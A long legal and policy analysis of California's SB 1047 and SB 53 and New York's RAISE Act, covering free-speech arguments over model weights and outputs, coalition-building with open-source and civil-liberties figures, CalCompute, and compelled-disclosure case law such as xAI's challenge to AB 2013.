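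Calvin took another argument about startups more seriously. A small company that the bill doesn't cover may still depend on a large open model, and it loses out if the bill makes Meta less willing to release the next one. Wiener did not address this argument in any of his three letters. By August, he was mostly right that small companies would have no duties under the bill, but the bill could still affect them.

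### Whether model weights are speech

Wiener did not mention the First Amendment in any of the three letters, and neither did Gandhi. Their correspondents had given them little reason to. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unconstitutional mainly because it would burden trade between states and was too vague. The firm cited *Reno v. ACLU* only in a footnote, to support the claim that vague rules make developers overcautious. Still, Chamber of Progress had publicly called the bill a prior restraint, and Wiener did not answer that claim in his letters. In his reply to Lofgren, he even listed, among California's other AI bills, one that banned deceptively altered election material. A federal judge blocked that law on free-speech grounds in October 2024.

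Law professors answered the speech claim instead. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) replied to civil-society groups and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, who had warned a federal agency that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment. Rozenshtein was not writing about SB 1047.

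Alan Rozenshtein, of the University of Minnesota, argued that people read *Bernstein* too broadly. The judges protected only source code and expressly avoided ruling on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. So code can be speech, but it does not automatically qualify.

Rozenshtein also argued that code is not speech just because people can learn something from it. He borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the padlock. If that made the padlock speech, robbing a bank would be speech too, since it teaches people how to rob banks. Rozenshtein thought the test should be whether the code's expressive function outweighs its practical one.

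He argued that model weights fail this test. He printed the source code of a toy model beside a list of its weights. Someone who knows a little programming could follow the code, but even an expert could not read the weights. People learn what weights do by running them or analysing them with other software. He rejected the comparison to scientific data, which is often unreadable too, arguing that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

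This is a good argument against treating every release of weights as speech, but Rozenshtein made two exceptions. The first was for a person who publishes weights as a protest. To restrict that, the government would have to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing the message. The second was for users, because a ban on weights might interfere with their right to use a model, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. Rozenshtein thought the second exception mattered little in practice, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and don't need the weights.

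That answer works for a rule that restricts only weights, such as an export control. It works less well for SB 1047, whose release ban also applied to models on a company's own servers, so users could not have turned to a hosted version of a model that was too dangerous to release. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted in the same federal consultation, argued that the First Amendment limits restrictions on both publishing and using open models. The claim about use is harder for Rozenshtein to dismiss.

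Some advocates of strict AI limits have also been cautious about the speech question. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) proposed a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group. He and Mark agreed that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but thought it probably does protect the text that models write. They also classed restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. So even if Rozenshtein is right about weights, a release ban may still face a serious constitutional challenge.

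Dean Ball reached a related conclusion from the other side in mid-2026. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, he urged opponents of AI restrictions to move beyond "'code is speech' copium" (false comfort) and find cases showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

### Whether a model's answers are speech

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a chatbot's answers are nobody's protected speech. They aren't the AI system's, because it has no constitutional rights. They aren't the developer's, because a developer builds a chatbot to discuss almost anything and has usually never thought of a particular answer, let alone endorsed it. They aren't the user's either, because asking a question is different from stating the answer. Salib concluded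 that a law against dangerous answers does not restrict anyone's speech in the ordinary sense.

The obvious reply is that the First Amendment also protects people who listen and read. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it, and the Court did so without considering whether the foreign senders had any rights. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had relied on users' rights in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), arguing that people use AI both to receive ideas and to express their own. This argument seems right for a chatbot that explains a political theory, but it matters less for a model that gives step-by-step instructions for releasing a pathogen, since the government can sometimes restrict such instructions even when a human writes them.

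Michel Paradis put more weight on editorial judgement in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). Paradis started from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which a majority of the Supreme Court had just indicated that social media companies exercise protected judgement when they decide which posts to show. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it trains a model to prefer some answers and refuse others. This argument directly challenges Salib's claim that developers express nothing through their models.

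But the comparison is imperfect, because a social media company applies its rules to posts people have already written, while a developer shapes answers that do not yet exist. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in her separate opinion in *Moody*, asking whether the First Amendment protects a company's decisions in the same way once it has handed them to an AI.

Salib, Rozenshtein and their colleague Doni Bloomfield later publicly defended SB 1047 against the speech objection. Wiener and Gandhi didn't use their arguments in the letters, even though the constitutional scholar Lawrence Lessig was among the bill's supporters. They may have thought it unwise, because Wiener was trying to convince open-source developers that he was on their side, and telling them that publishing a model is not speech would have done little to help.

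### Bores and Gounardes on the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act's sponsors argued mainly that companies could comply with it. In May 2025, congressional Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) called the proposal "abdication" and wrote that sensible rules like theirs could protect people while the AI industry thrived.

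By August, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI law. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), the RAISE Act's two sponsors argued that this disproved the claim that leading developers could not follow safeguards like those in the bill. They called that claim "always a lie".

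This is a fairly strong reply to complaints about feasibility, and stronger than they made it sound, because companies that accept the code's safety chapter agree not to put a model on the market unless they judge its most serious risks acceptable. That commitment is close to the release ban that was still in the RAISE Act, although the code lets each company set its own standard of acceptable risk.

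The argument is weaker for open-weight developers because Meta had refused to sign the code. Such developers might still be able to comply, but the sponsors could not cite Meta's agreement as evidence of this.

The European example is also no answer to the compelled-speech objection that NetChoice had sent to Hochul in June. The First Amendment does not bind the European Union, and a company can agree to publish what an American state could not force it to publish. Bores's earlier remark that his bill required less than companies had already promised does not answer the objection either. Neither he nor Gounardes mentioned free speech or open-source developers in the May or August statement, although the AI Alliance had warned in June that their bill would probably act as a ban on large open models.

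## Recruiting: open-source and civil-liberties figures who joined, and those who did not

Wiener could correct mistakes about SB 1047, but many open-source developers did not trust him to judge what would hurt them. In August 2024, Lawrence Lessig and Yoshua Bengio, who had much better standing among those developers, defended the bill. Lessig had spent decades arguing for freer sharing of software and culture, and Bengio was one of the founders of modern AI research.

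### Lawrence Lessig on licences and circuit breakers

Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, is probably the best-known figure in the free-culture movement, whose members want people to be able to share and build on creative work much as programmers do with open-source code. In 2001 he co-founded Creative Commons, whose standard licences let authors and artists give the public permission in advance to share or build on their work. He has also served on the boards of the EFF and the Free Software Foundation. In 2024 he represented, without charge, current and former OpenAI employees who had published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about AI risks.

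In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) replied to members of Congress who had written that SB 1047 would make an open model's original developer liable for other people's misuse. He thought this was wrong because misuse alone would not make a developer liable. The bill required the developer to take reasonable care that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. He asked which other American industry may sell products that create such a risk without regulation or liability, unless legislators have explicitly exempted it.

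Open-source developers usually publish software under a licence that disclaims liability for failures. Lessig, who had helped write some of the world's most widely used public licences, thought this might well make sense for ordinary economic harm. A company whose free accounting program gets its taxes wrong chose the program and accepted its terms. But a licence does not protect a developer from claims by strangers whom the software harms, as Calvin had also argued. When the possible harm is so large, Lessig saw no good reason to excuse developers from the duty of care that everyone else has.

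Lessig did not explain what reasonable care would require of a developer who publishes model weights and can never take them back. Many open-source developers could accept a duty of care in principle and still fear that a court would decide there was no safe way to release a powerful model.

The members of Congress had also warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around open models, because no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could turn off. Lessig compared the shutdown requirement to requiring circuit breakers in electrical grids, which does not ruin companies that make electrical products. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their own models and to describe when they would do so, but it did not require them to shut any down. Lessig also asked whether the members would want a developer to leave a model running while it caused mass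 casualties.

He then argued that circuit breakers would help the open-source world. A company that builds its product on an unreasonably dangerous model might face lawsuits itself, so it should prefer a model that somebody can stop.

This last step does not work for downloaded models. A circuit breaker protects a house because it is wired into the house, but as Lessig himself pointed out, the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. The developer's switch would therefore not protect a startup running its own copy of an open model. Lessig's more modest claim, that the duty did not threaten such startups, was correct and was enough to answer the members of Congress.

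Lessig also wrote that nothing in SB 1047 would restrict access to open models. This was wrong because the bill still contained a release ban. He did not discuss whether publishing a model is speech, although he is a constitutional scholar. His essay appeared on 30 August, two days after the Assembly passed the bill, when Newsom was the only official left to persuade.

### Yoshua Bengio on open source

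Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His Montreal laboratory developed Theano, an early open-source library for building neural networks. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) called himself "a lifelong supporter of open source" but did not think openness was always good.

His example was an open-source model that people were using to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale. The developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall copies already in circulation. The example does not show that SB 1047 would have helped, since the bill covered only the most expensive models and much larger disasters.

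More generally, Bengio wanted a democratic process to decide how much risk is acceptable. If one company publishes a dangerous model, everyone has to live with the result, including people who would have judged the risk too high. Without a law, he argued, the decision falls to whichever company is "most reckless or overconfident".

Bengio's reply to open-source developers was better than Lessig's because he admitted that the bill would require something difficult of them. He praised the limit on the shutdown duty, which he said was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. But he expected developers of much more advanced open models would have to do far more than forbid illegal uses in their terms of service.

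*Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's article, so Wiener was almost certainly looking for supporters like him. But Bengio had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction the year before and had become one of the most prominent scientists warning about advanced AI, so he was hardly a convert. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a much more active champion of open models than Bengio, opposed the bill.

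### CalCompute as an offer

Wiener's side also offered academics and small developers CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. It appealed to some of the same hopes as open models, since both let people outside the largest companies work on advanced AI. In a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), Wiener promised that CalCompute would allow "startups, researchers, and community groups" to help develop large-scale systems. When SB 1047 passed the Senate, Economic Security California Action (2024) mentioned the cluster directly under the headline of its statement. The Economic Security Project later presented it as a public option in a market dominated by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

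Several critics of the bill liked CalCompute, the proposed computing cluster. The EFF (2024) wanted to rebuild the bill around it, but only if California funded the cluster fully and kept it independent of the companies it was supposed to compete with. The EFF was particularly worried about secretive contracts. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) also applauded the proposal. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections but criticised much of the rest of the bill.

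None of these critics later endorsed SB 1047. They could want public computing power and still reject the bill's safety rules, especially since another California bill that year, SB 893, proposed a state AI research hub without such rules. The public computing cluster also did not resolve the complaint about open release, since a startup that builds on Meta's Llama models gains little from cheaper computing if Meta stops publishing those models.

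The CalCompute offer became less impressive over time. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a letter that the R Street Institute signed with Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and others, complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute to "a mere feasibility study". These groups had many other reasons to oppose the bill, but SB 53 did not give CalCompute a firm budget either. It requires a consortium to deliver a plan by 1 January 2027, but only if legislators fund it.

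In August 2025, Encode (2025) and its co-sponsors told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that CalCompute would "democratize AI research" and that its provisions would add no cost to the state because they depended on later funding. Both statements can be true, but an unfunded plan is of little use to academics who need computing power. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the cluster uncontroversial but likely unfeasible.

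SB 53 does not guarantee open-source developers a seat on the fourteen-member consortium that develops the plan. Four members come from universities and national laboratories, four are technical experts, three represent labour, and three represent ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups. An open-source developer could fill one of the expert seats.

CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, may have been the main attraction for the University of California, which supported SB 53 but was not among SB 1047's registered supporters in June 2024. At that time, SB 1047 would have put the cluster under the state's Department of Technology, although Wiener had promised to move it into the university system. SB 53 requires the consortium planning the cluster to try to place it within the University of California, and allows the university to accept private donations to build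 it.

### Talks with the open-source and digital-rights groups

SB 1047's sponsors were in contact with the EFF early. In a letter of 26 March 2024, the EFF thanked them for "open and ongoing" discussions and invited more. By August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were thanking Wiener's staff for their willingness to engage. The three organisations quoted Wiener's praise of open source and suggested that he write a better legal definition of open AI with a body such as the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. After the bill passed, Mozilla still asked Newsom to pursue alternatives.

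These exchanges were friendlier than the fight on social media and may have contributed to some of the amendments, but none of the four organisations gave its endorsement. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also had not registered a position on SB 53 by the time of the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis.

Wiener gave his own account in October 2025 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast hosted by the law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. He had published an outline of SB 1047 in 2023 and texted the link to venture capitalists, senior people in technology and others, including some he expected to dislike it. Hardly anyone answered. He then sent around a draft of the bill, and some of the people who told him it looked reasonable later opposed it. He recalled very little discussion in the three months after he introduced the bill, until a few large accounts on X attacked it.

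Wiener's memory of those months is too simple. The EFF sent its detailed criticism less than seven weeks after he introduced the bill, and Chamber of Progress also objected that March. He named no civil-liberties or open-source organisation among the people he had approached in 2023. He traced the bill's origins to dinners and salons with AI researchers and startup founders who were worried about safety. If open-source groups were largely missing from those early conversations, they had less chance to influence the bill's basic design, which Mozilla and its partners still wanted to change in August.

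Wiener later tried to widen the conversation with *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, in which he invited suggestions and promised a town hall. Calvin also discussed the bill with Dean Ball, one of its sharpest critics, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*.

### Who registered support

A California Assembly committee listed the formal positions on SB 1047 in June 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did the same for SB 53 in September 2025. The two lists show how the coalition changed.

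| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 39 | 54, counting Encode's three entries once |
| Support if amended | EFF and Oakland Privacy | None |
| Opponents | 19 | 5 |
| Oppose unless amended | 2 | 4 |
| Labour supporters | SEIU California | SEIU California, the California Federation of Labor Unions and an ironworkers' council |
| Children's, parents' and youth groups in support | Encode Justice | Encode and about a dozen others |
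| Major open-source organisations | None on either side | None on either side |

Only about ten supporters appear on the lists for both SB 1047 and SB 53. In 2024 most of SB 1047's supporters were AI safety organisations, small AI companies and investors. Many of SB 53's new supporters had no particular connection to AI research.

Oakland Privacy, which grew out of a campaign against a city surveillance centre, moved from conditional to full support. The committee did not print the group's reasons, but SB 53 had none of SB 1047's rules on identifying cloud customers, which may well have made it easier for an anti-surveillance group to accept.

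The Center for Digital Democracy, a Washington group that campaigns against commercial tracking online, also supported SB 53, giving Wiener two allies with credibility on privacy. Neither group is as prominent in free-speech law as the EFF or the ACLU, which were both absent from the SB 53 list. The two allies' support is decent evidence that privacy advocates found SB 53 acceptable, but much weaker evidence of what free-speech lawyers thought.

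Lessig and Bengio do not seem to have brought their communities with them. A year after Lessig's essay, neither Creative Commons nor the EFF was on SB 53's list of supporters. *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted eight people in favour of the bill. Most were AI researchers, including Berkeley's Stuart Russell, or technology executives, and none spoke for open-source developers or a civil-liberties group.

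One reason may be that open-source developers have no organisation that can take a position on their behalf. Lessig could lend the bill his reputation, but he could not speak for the thousands of programmers who use Creative Commons licences or download open models. The California Federation of Labor Unions, by contrast, can speak for unions with more than two million members. Legislators also know these groups from many other fights and have reasons to keep them happy.

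The children's groups argued instead that legislators had failed to act when social media began and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Encode (2025) and the youth group Design It For Us made this case in a letter to Newsom on 24 September 2025, joined by 21 other organisations, many of which had campaigned against harms from social media. The signatories cited Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who had exposed problems at Facebook's parent company without the protections that SB 53 would give AI employees.

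The comparison works well for whistleblowers but is weaker for the rest of SB 53, because the bill deals with disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most of the harms that had brought these groups into politics fall far below that threshold. The letter did not mention open models or the First Amendment.

Some of the new allies may have made civil-liberties groups harder to recruit. The Parents Television and Media Council, which signed the letter, has long campaigned for stricter enforcement of broadcast indecency rules. The EFF and the ACLU have opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that several of the children's groups supported, because they expected it to make websites remove lawful speech. But safety advocates, children's groups and the ACLU all opposed federal plans to override state AI laws in 2025.

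### Newsom's experts

Newsom brought critics and supporters together more successfully than Wiener had. His working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025), set out the recommendations behind SB 53's disclosure rules. Wiener said two of the group's three leaders had opposed SB 1047, while the third was more sympathetic. The group's senior advisers included Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who has long argued for open models, and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor known for defending an open internet.

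The group advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. Defenders of open models had been promoting this idea. Liang and three other contributors to the report had argued for the same test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper they wrote with researchers from EleutherAI and Hugging Face, among others. Committee staff then cited the group's advice to explain how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. This influence is easy to miss on the lists of supporters, because the idea could reach the bill's text without an endorsement from EleutherAI or Hugging Face.

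### Dean Ball's change of position

Dean Ball is the best example of a critic who moved closer to Wiener. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), he wrote that SB 1047 seemed designed to satisfy a small group of people who saw widespread AI as a threat to human existence. He called its references to escaping models "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

Some of his views were already compatible with a disclosure law. On a Lawfare podcast after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the whole industry. In October 2024, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries about catastrophic risks, published a proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. They still disagreed about SB 1047, but both thought the public knew too little about what AI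 companies were building.

They proposed that companies tell the public when a model in development first reaches a major new capability. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their reasons for believing a model will not cause a catastrophe. Regulators would not have to approve those reasons. They also wanted to protect whistleblowers, using the last version of SB 1047 as a starting point.

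SB 53 adopted only part of this. It does not require companies to publish the goals they train into their models or to announce new capabilities before release. Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, supported the bill.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. SB 53's heaviest duties depend partly on a company's revenue, so on this point the bill was closer to Ball's view than to that of Newsom's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

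In August 2025, after a few months as a White House adviser, Ball praised SB 53's drafters for their "respect for technical reality" and some "legislative restraint", according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. He told Transformer that the bill would not settle most Americans' worries about AI but could still be "worth doing". After Newsom signed it, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praised the law, for leaving room to experiment while giving the state information about new risks.

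Ball had supported transparency before SB 53 existed, and Wiener dropped the liability rules and the release ban that Ball had opposed, so the bill changed more than Ball's views did. Ball also did not become a dependable ally of people who want stricter laws. By mid-2026 he was urging opponents of AI restrictions to look for better First Amendment arguments.

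## Whether disclosure laws escape the free-speech objection in court

SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act contain no release ban, but they still make companies publish statements about the dangers of their own products. That leaves them open to the compelled-speech objection, which Hedger raised when he asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Whether a court would accept the objection depends largely on which of three tests it uses, and since 2018 it has become much harder to predict which one a court will choose.

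### Three tests for compelled speech

When a law dictates what someone must say, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test for the state. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test.

Courts apply easier tests to laws that regulate commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged electricity use. Under that case's test, a law must directly advance a substantial state interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

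The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose those costs. Under the test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that they review under this test.

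A company challenging a disclosure law can make it harder to defend in two ways. It can argue that the required statement isn't commercial speech, which would bring in strict scrutiny. If that fails, it can argue that the statement is opinion or disputed science, or that *Zauderer* only lets states correct misleading advertisements. Either of these fallback arguments, if accepted, would move the case to the *Central Hudson* test.

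### Rulings since 2018

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient *Zauderer* test less dependable. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Although the notice was accurate, the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Court added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings long considered permissible, and California would surely quote that remark in defence of SB 53.

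Most of the relevant later rulings come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. But it later blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so those rulings are a problem for SB 53, though not a fatal one. In the cancer cases, California had prescribed a message that the businesses disputed, whereas under SB 53 an AI developer writes its own assessment and can say that the risk is low.

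Two rulings from 2024 are closer to the AI laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* was about a California law requiring large social media companies to report how they moderated content, including whether their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The appeals panel reversed that decision and applied strict scrutiny. It accepted that a company's existing rules might be commercial speech, but thought the company's opinions about those rules, and its reasons for them, were a different kind of speech.

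*NetChoice v. Bonta*, the case Hedger relied on, concerned a California law on children's privacy and safety online. Before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report on whether the feature could expose them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The company had to give the report to the attorney general on request. California pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the panel held that they were compelled speech anyway and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. Confidentiality alone therefore doesn't protect SB 53's summaries to the Office of Emergency Services from a free-speech challenge.

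Hedger read the ruling too broadly, as covering any duty to describe how a company reduces the risk of harm. The panel wrote that requiring businesses to measure and report certain other risks might raise no problem. It objected to the law before it because the risk in question was that children would encounter speech the state disfavoured. The AI laws concern the risk of mass death or enormous damage. Hedger did not mention the panel's passage on other risks, which is probably the best answer to him in the case law.

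The Ninth Circuit also ruled more favorably for the state in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). The case concerned an Oregon law that required drug companies to report pricing information, which the state then published unless it was a trade secret. The panel treated the reports as commercial speech even though they did not advertise anything. It reasoned that tests designed for voluntary advertising fit poorly when a company speaks only because the law requires it. In July 2026, a request to suspend the ruling was still pending at the Supreme Court.

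### xAI's case against the training-data law

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has brought the case that will probably matter most to SB 53, although it challenges a different California law, AB 2013. That law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there was, and whether it contained personal information or copyrighted works. Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction.

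On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order at length. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone who wants medical answers, for instance, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI had argued that the law's real aim was to influence its models' views by exposing supposed bias in their data. Bernal answered that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute showed a plan to censor models.

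He then chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial but was reluctant to extend *Zauderer* so far beyond misleading advertising. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the appeal, argues that this was a mistake. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit had decided that *Zauderer* applies even when a state isn't trying to prevent deception. The group has the better argument under current Ninth Circuit precedent, though the Supreme Court could still narrow the test.

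Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood required for a preliminary injunction. He left open whether the state had demanded more than it needed to inform consumers. He also faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A company with stronger evidence of how disclosure would harm it might do better.

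Two other parts of xAI's case are less threatening to SB 53. Bernal doubted that AB 2013 was unconstitutionally vague, because it follows the loose phrase "high-level summary" with a specific list of topics. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe an approach, then lists what the description must cover. xAI also argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which Sokhansanj calls a "safety valve", although this means the public learns less.

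The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California argues for the lenient review of factual product disclosures. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in the district court, and AB 2013 remains in force.

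xAI challenges AB 2013 only as it applies to xAI, so a victory could formally exempt just that company, but the court's reasoning would apply much more widely. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that a broad ruling could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group backing California, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low" but thought a win would have severe consequences.

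The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a leading free-speech organisation, supports California in the appeal. In its brief, the institute argues for a relaxed standard of review when a law helps accurate information about commercial products reach the public (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center joined a separate coalition brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. Neither brief defends every disclosure a state might demand. The coalition's brief relies heavily on comparing training data to the ingredients on a food label, and that comparison is much less useful for a company's prediction about bioweapons.

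xAI has so far had more success against a prohibition. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images after the company sued, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The contrast fits the idea that disclosure laws are easier to defend than bans, but it rests on two early rulings by different courts on very different laws.

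### The climate ruling of November 2026

Nine days before the xAI argument, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California laws that make large companies publish information about climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the panel declined to block the first law, SB 253, from requiring companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the panel held that California probably could not make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, which SB 253 would have required from 2027. It also held that the second law, SB 261, probably violated the First Amendment by making companies publish reports every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them.

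FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) reports that the judges spent much of the January hearing testing the distinction between standardised factual data and narrative that depends on judgement. The result broadly follows that distinction, which separates a company's metered electricity use from its predictions of how a hotter climate will affect its business.

The ruling threatens the part of SB 53 that deals with risk. Like SB 261, SB 53 applies its heaviest publication duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it requires them to write about disasters that may never happen. If a court treats all public assessments of future risk alike, California will probably lose that part of the law.

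There is good reason to treat SB 53 differently from SB 261. SB 53 makes a developer discuss what its own product might do to other people, whereas SB 261 made a company discuss how the climate might affect its finances, whatever it sold. SB 53's requirement is much closer to a safety warning, which *NIFLA* left room for. California also has a stronger interest in preventing a biological attack than in telling investors about a company's exposure to drought. The comparison with SB 261 still makes a challenge to SB 53 more promising than it looked in the summer, but these differences leave the outcome unsettled.

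### Facts and judgements in SB 53

Most of what SB 53 requires developers to say falls somewhere between an ingredient list and an opinion column.

| What a developer must disclose | Who must disclose it | Fact or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, supported languages and types of output | All frontier developers | Fact |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | All frontier developers | Fact about the company's plans and terms |
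| How far outside evaluators took part | Large developers | Mostly fact |
| How the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Large developers | A policy, based on a judgement |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large developers | A mixture, often ending in a judgement |

The disclosures in the first two rows should survive either commercial-speech test. Customers can plainly use the information, nobody disputes a fact like a release date, and publishing it costs almost nothing. Even a judge who followed Bernal in applying *Central Hudson* would have trouble finding the requirement more extensive than necessary.

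Suppose a large developer tests whether its new model helps people without scientific training plan a nerve-agent attack. Twenty volunteers try with the model, and twenty others try with only a search engine. The group with the model scores slightly higher, but below the level at which the company's framework calls for extra safeguards. The company concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

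The number of volunteers and their scores are facts. The level that triggers extra safeguards is a company policy, which the company can state accurately even if others disagree with it. Only the conclusion that the risk is acceptable is an opinion. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessment and its results, so a careful company could report mostly facts and its own policies. It would still have to judge which attacks were worth testing and what a slightly higher score meant.

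California's best argument would be that SB 53 requires a company to report an assessment without dictating its conclusion. The developer chooses the tests and the threshold, and can explain why it thinks critics exaggerate the danger. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology makes the same argument for AB 2013, under which xAI writes its own summary and can add any context it likes. California could also cite the distinction in *X Corp.* and argue that a safety framework is an existing company policy, much like a website's terms of service.

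But a law can compel speech without setting a standard. The social media law in *X Corp.* did not require companies to remove hate speech, or even to define it. The panel still objected that companies would have to reveal their views on topics the state chose. A developer could make the same objection to SB 53. SB 53 also requires a large developer with no safety framework to write one, not just to publish an existing document. That weakens the comparison with terms of service, though less for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that had published safety frameworks before the law existed.

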